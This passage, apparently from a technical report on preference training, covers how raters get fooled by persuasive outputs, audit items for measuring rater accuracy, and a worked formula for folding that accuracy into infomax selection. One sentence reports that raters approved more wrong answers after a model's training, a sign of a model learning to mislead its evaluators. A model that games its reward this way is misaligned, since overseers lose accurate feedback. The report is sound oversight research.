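A "cannot tell" option helps only if the people who would be wrong use it. Suppose 30 of 100 raters can check a comparison and choose the better output. Of the other 70, 60 choose the persuasive output and 10 choose the better one, so the better output wins only 40 percent of the votes. If half of the 60 and half of the 10 abstain, it wins 54 percent of the remaining votes. But if only the 10 who weren't persuaded abstain, its share falls to 33 percent.

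Jain and colleagues gave raters a similar way to abstain but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. Their results therefore don't show whether labels improve when raters can abstain freely. Abstaining also leaves a pair uncertain, so an exploration method may keep requesting a label for it unless the developer sends the pair to a better rater or removes it.

A developer can detect errors that raters don't notice by mixing in audit items, which are comparisons with known answers. The developer can make these by planting a mistake in a correct output or by using tasks with reliable tests. Audit items have to resemble the outputs that exploration selects, because a rater who pays enough attention to pass easy items could still be fooled by a sophisticated argument.

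Estimating rater accuracy for each type of output takes many items of that type. With 100 items, an observed accuracy of 55 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the raters could easily be guessing. With 400, the standard error is about 2.5 points. The developer should also count approvals of bad outputs separately from rejections of good ones, since approving bad outputs usually does more harm.

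These estimates can go out of date. Wen and colleagues' raters approved many more wrong answers after the model's training than before it, so an audit at the start would have greatly overstated their later reliability. Audits are also hardest to build where they matter most, because nobody can write an answer key for outputs whose quality can't be established.

### Taking rater accuracy into account when selecting outputs

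With audit results, a developer could favor comparisons that are both uncertain and likely to get a right label. Infomax can be adapted to do this. Let p be the probability that accurate raters would prefer output A, and let q be the probability that an actual rater reports what an accurate rater would have chosen. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the actual rater chooses A with probability

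(1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

If the ensemble members' estimates of p have variance V, their predictions of the actual label have a variance of only (2q − 1)²V. The adapted rule would choose the pair with the highest ratio of this second variance to the cost of a label.

The figures below are invented.

| Pair and rater | V | q | (2q − 1)²V | Relative cost | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
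| Legal arguments, ordinary rater | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Recipes, ordinary rater | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0128 | 1 | 0.0128 |
| Legal arguments, lawyer | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.0576 | 4 | 0.0144 |

Ordinary infomax would select the legal arguments because the ensemble disagrees about them most. If only ordinary raters were available, the adapted rule would select the recipes instead. If a lawyer were available at four times the cost of an ordinary rater, the rule would select the legal arguments and send them to the lawyer. At five times the cost, it would select the recipes again.

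The reward model has to use the same accuracy estimates when it learns from the labels. Gupta and colleagues do something similar for image classifiers by adding a layer that learns how often labelers confuse one class with another. But they assume these error rates are the same for every image in a class. A correction for persuasive outputs would need different rates for different types of output, and for errors in each direction.

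Under the formula, a rater who is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 70 percent of the time, provided that the developer knows this and reverses the labels. Audit estimates are probably too uncertain to rely on for that, so it would be safer to give pairs with q below 0.5 a value of zero and leave them unlabeled.

Pessimism becomes more useful after this kind of selection. The reward model hasn't learned from misleading labels on the outputs that raters can't judge, so it stays uncertain about them, and a pessimistic reward still penalizes them in final training. This penalty also steers the language model away from any excellent outputs of those types.

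The papers on infomax, Thompson sampling and the exploration bonuses did not test a term for rater accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested a related idea in fact-checking, accepting the AI system's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and using the majority verdict of human raters otherwise. Accuracy across all sentences rose from 87.7 percent for the AI system alone to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when the raters also saw evidence.

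This worked because people judged 71.3 percent of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI system. But people did worse on those sentences than on the full set, where their majority verdicts were right 80.6 percent of the time. The AI system was a fact-checker, not a reward model, but the result is some evidence that outputs an AI system is unsure about are also harder for people to judge.

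Xu and colleagues tried several rules of this kind on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 percent of questions, and those questions were hard to identify from the model's confidence. A selection rule for preference training would therefore probably need direct estimates of human accuracy, such as from audits. Neither experiment trained a language model on its labels, so the effect of such a rule on true quality is still unknown.
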